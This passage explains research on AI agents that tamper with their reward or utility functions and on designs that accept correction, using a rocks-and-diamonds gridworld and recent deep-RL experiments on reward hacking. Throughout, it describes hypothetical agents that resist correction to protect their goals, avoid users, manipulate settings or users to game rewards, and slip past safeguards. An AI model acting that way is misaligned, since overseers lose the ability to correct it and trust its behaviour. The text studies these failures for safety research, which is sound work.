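The hedonistic agent types the command that replaces its utility function. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its new utility, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it might replace its utility function or damage its own circuits by accident. Only the realistic agent protects its goal, because it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function.

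Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes at most harmless modifications. Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy makes none, so the agent might adopt a different one. Everitt and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. It also doesn't cover the agent altering the chess program so that lost games count as wins, because that changes the input to the utility function, not the function itself.

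A realistic agent's tendency to preserve its first utility function can cause problems even when nobody is trying to correct it. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned more, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so the agent may also remove its own tendency to explore and then keep false beliefs about the world.

### An agent that makes no plans for change

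The ignorant agent's indifference seemed like a defect in 2016, but in 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed much the same indifference as a remedy, drawing on work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. The agent judges the future by its current reward function and plans as though it will keep that function, even if experience suggests otherwise. Because its plans ignore how a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has no reason to resist correction.

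In the grid, this agent sets out to fetch the rock. The user's tile is on its path, and the agent has no reason to go around, so it steps on the tile. This changes its settings, and from then on it fetches the diamond. It doesn't touch the settings tiles because doing so would gain it nothing.

This success is partly due to the layout. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. It would also have no reason to avoid a settings tile in its path. A designer has to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that users can change it. The agent can also waste work, for example by filling the goal area with rocks that it later has to clear out to make room for diamonds.

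Two common learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, may differ in this way. Both estimate the value of each action partly from the estimated value of what comes next. SARSA uses the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning uses the best action available. Suppose a robot could earn 1 by crossing a hall, but people always stop it once it is there. With a discount factor of 0.9, SARSA learns that entering the hall is worth 0, so the robot has a reason to avoid it. Q-learning can go on valuing entry at 0.9, as if nobody would interfere. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA naturally take future changes into account, while Q-learning ignores them.

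### Three assumptions about the reward function

The arguments about these agents depend on arrows that are missing from the diagrams, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the world.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can read the function, and an agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Several of Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation fit this description. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products, and one that has lost a war might accept new goals that keep part of the old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed.

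The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that seeing a new one doesn't help the agent predict the world. For example, if a user hurries to correct a wrong setting when there are diamonds nearby but doesn't bother otherwise, an agent looking for diamonds could spoil its own setting and watch the user to find out whether any are near. Only an agent that foresees changes to its reward function needs this assumption. An agent that doesn't foresee them can plan as though its later self will never look at the new settings, and so expect to learn nothing from them.

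Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that it can reward the agent for what happens in the world but not for changes to the reward function itself. A designer worried that an agent will resist correction might add a bonus for every correction it accepts, but the agent would then have a reason to keep breaking its own settings so that the user had to repair them.

Everitt and colleagues accept that many real situations won't fully meet these conditions, and suggest judging case by case how much that matters. Privacy looks especially hard to guarantee for an agent whose developers routinely inspect it and decide what to do with it.

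### Learning what the user intends

An agent that makes no plans for correction can't seek it out either. To get an agent that does, the designer can treat the intended settings $\Theta^*$ as a fact that the agent doesn't know, and treat whatever users do as evidence about it. A direct-learning agent values a state by averaging over the possibilities:

$$\hat R(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s;\Theta^*) \mid \text{evidence}\big]$$

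Suppose this agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds without rocks or rocks without diamonds. If it fetches either object without asking, it can expect to earn 0, because +1 and −1 are equally likely at each step. If it spends 5 of its 100 steps visiting the user, it can expect to earn 1 on each of the other 95. It therefore goes straight to the user and then fetches the diamond.

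The calculation works only if the agent accounts for what it would learn while carrying out the plan. If it instead scores every future by its best guess from the evidence so far, the visit to the user looks worthless, because the guess never improves within the plan. The result is another agent that ignores future changes.

The agent's starting beliefs can determine whether it asks the user what they want. If it begins 99% sure that the user wants rocks, fetching the rock without asking has an expected value of 98, compared with 95 for asking first, so it never asks. The agent also needs a rule for how users' behaviour depends on what they intend. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule from experience. Designers commonly assume that users act more or less rationally towards their goal. This assumption describes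 honest evidence, but evidence that the agent has tampered with may not look like rational behaviour. With a bad rule, the agent may dismiss a correct update as uninformative.

A counterfactual agent doesn't need that rule to be specified. It predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy from the start, and then maximizes that function as best it can. In the grid, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent has learned from exploring how the user changes the settings, so it can predict that the user would have ended up rewarding diamonds. Its actual actions can't change what would have happened under the harmless policy, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user or the settings.

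People sometimes correct an agent because of what it has done. Suppose a user sees that pushing diamonds scratches the floor and changes the settings to stop the agent from pushing them. If the agent had followed the harmless policy, it would have pushed nothing and the user would have seen no scratches, so the agent may ignore the update.

The table compares the five designs with one rock and one diamond available. It assumes that the direct learner starts out unsure and trusts the user.

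| Design | What it does about the settings | What it brings | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Makes both +1 | Rock and diamond | 0 |
| Present function, foresees changes | Avoids the user to keep them as they are | Rock | −1 |
| Present function, ignores changes | Meets the user on its way | Diamond | 1 |
| Direct learner | Goes to the user to find out what is intended | Diamond | 1 |
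| Counterfactual agent | Works out what they would have become | Diamond | 1 |

The two learning designs in the table can take a lot of computation. They also give the agent a reason to seek more information about the intended reward, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user by force. However, the agent can also plan for several possible corrections at once, which may make it more careful about side effects.

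Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns the intended reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning began to go wrong, users could replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them. Everitt and colleagues also consider locking away or encrypting the reward process, but expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences.

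### Trying the designs on trained agents

These results concern ideal planners that know what their options are. Researchers have tested few of these ideas on neural networks, which learn by trial and error. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes an early attempt, in which people give feedback on an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out. An action that inflates approval therefore gets no special credit for doing so. In the paper's experiments, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with this decoupled approval avoided tampering and still did their task well.

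Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a trained version of the agent that judges changes by its current reward function. Their agent learns a model of the reward from experience. When it receives a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for a while on its stored experience, adding the new experience for only one of them. It then scores how each copy would behave, using its current reward model and value estimates, and keeps the new experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other.

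If these scores are always within ε of the true return, the method rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε, but ε is not guaranteed to be small.

One test used a variant of rocks and diamonds in which a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The agent first trained in a version without the switch. Ordinary deep Q-learning learned to exploit the switch, so an algorithm that ignores future changes to the reward isn't protected if it still learns from whatever reward it receives. The new agent did about as well on the true objective as an agent trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues report the same result in all seven environments they tested, which included three simulated robots.

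The forecast has to cover more than one training step. When the researchers compared the agent before and after a single step, the check did not reliably prevent reward hacking. By the time a single step changed the agent's behaviour, its value estimates and reward model already favoured the hack. Giving rejected experiences a large penalty worked less well than discarding them. The penalties trained the forecast copies to avoid the hack, so the check could no longer predict where a new experience of it would lead.

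The method made training on the simulated robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. It also needs some early experience that contains no hacks. In a simple game about moving a box, 300 steps of this experience were enough for every agent to avoid the hack, but agents with none did no better than ordinary ones. For the robots, random movements provided this experience because they were very unlikely to set off the hack.

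A method that took much less computation did almost as well. The researchers froze the reward model after early training and kept training the agent on the model's predictions instead of the rewards it received. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven environments, including rocks and diamonds. It failed badly in a world where a supervisor was always present in early training but absent half the time later. The frozen model no longer captured the true reward there, and nine of the ten agents did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. In the remaining environment, a version of the tomato-watering world, the comparison was unfair because the researchers gave only the checking method an accurate model of which tomatoes were wet.

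The variant of rocks and diamonds omits the harder half of the original problem, which is whether the agent accepts correction. Its agent starts with the right reward function and has no user to correct it, so the experiment tests only whether the agent resists corruption. Opryshko and colleagues warn that their method can entrench bad initial preferences. An agent whose early training rewarded rocks would probably forecast that the corrected rewards would lead it to gather diamonds, give that future a low score and reject the correction. A frozen reward model also blocks correction, but the designers decide when to unfreeze it, and the agent's scores don't affect that decision.
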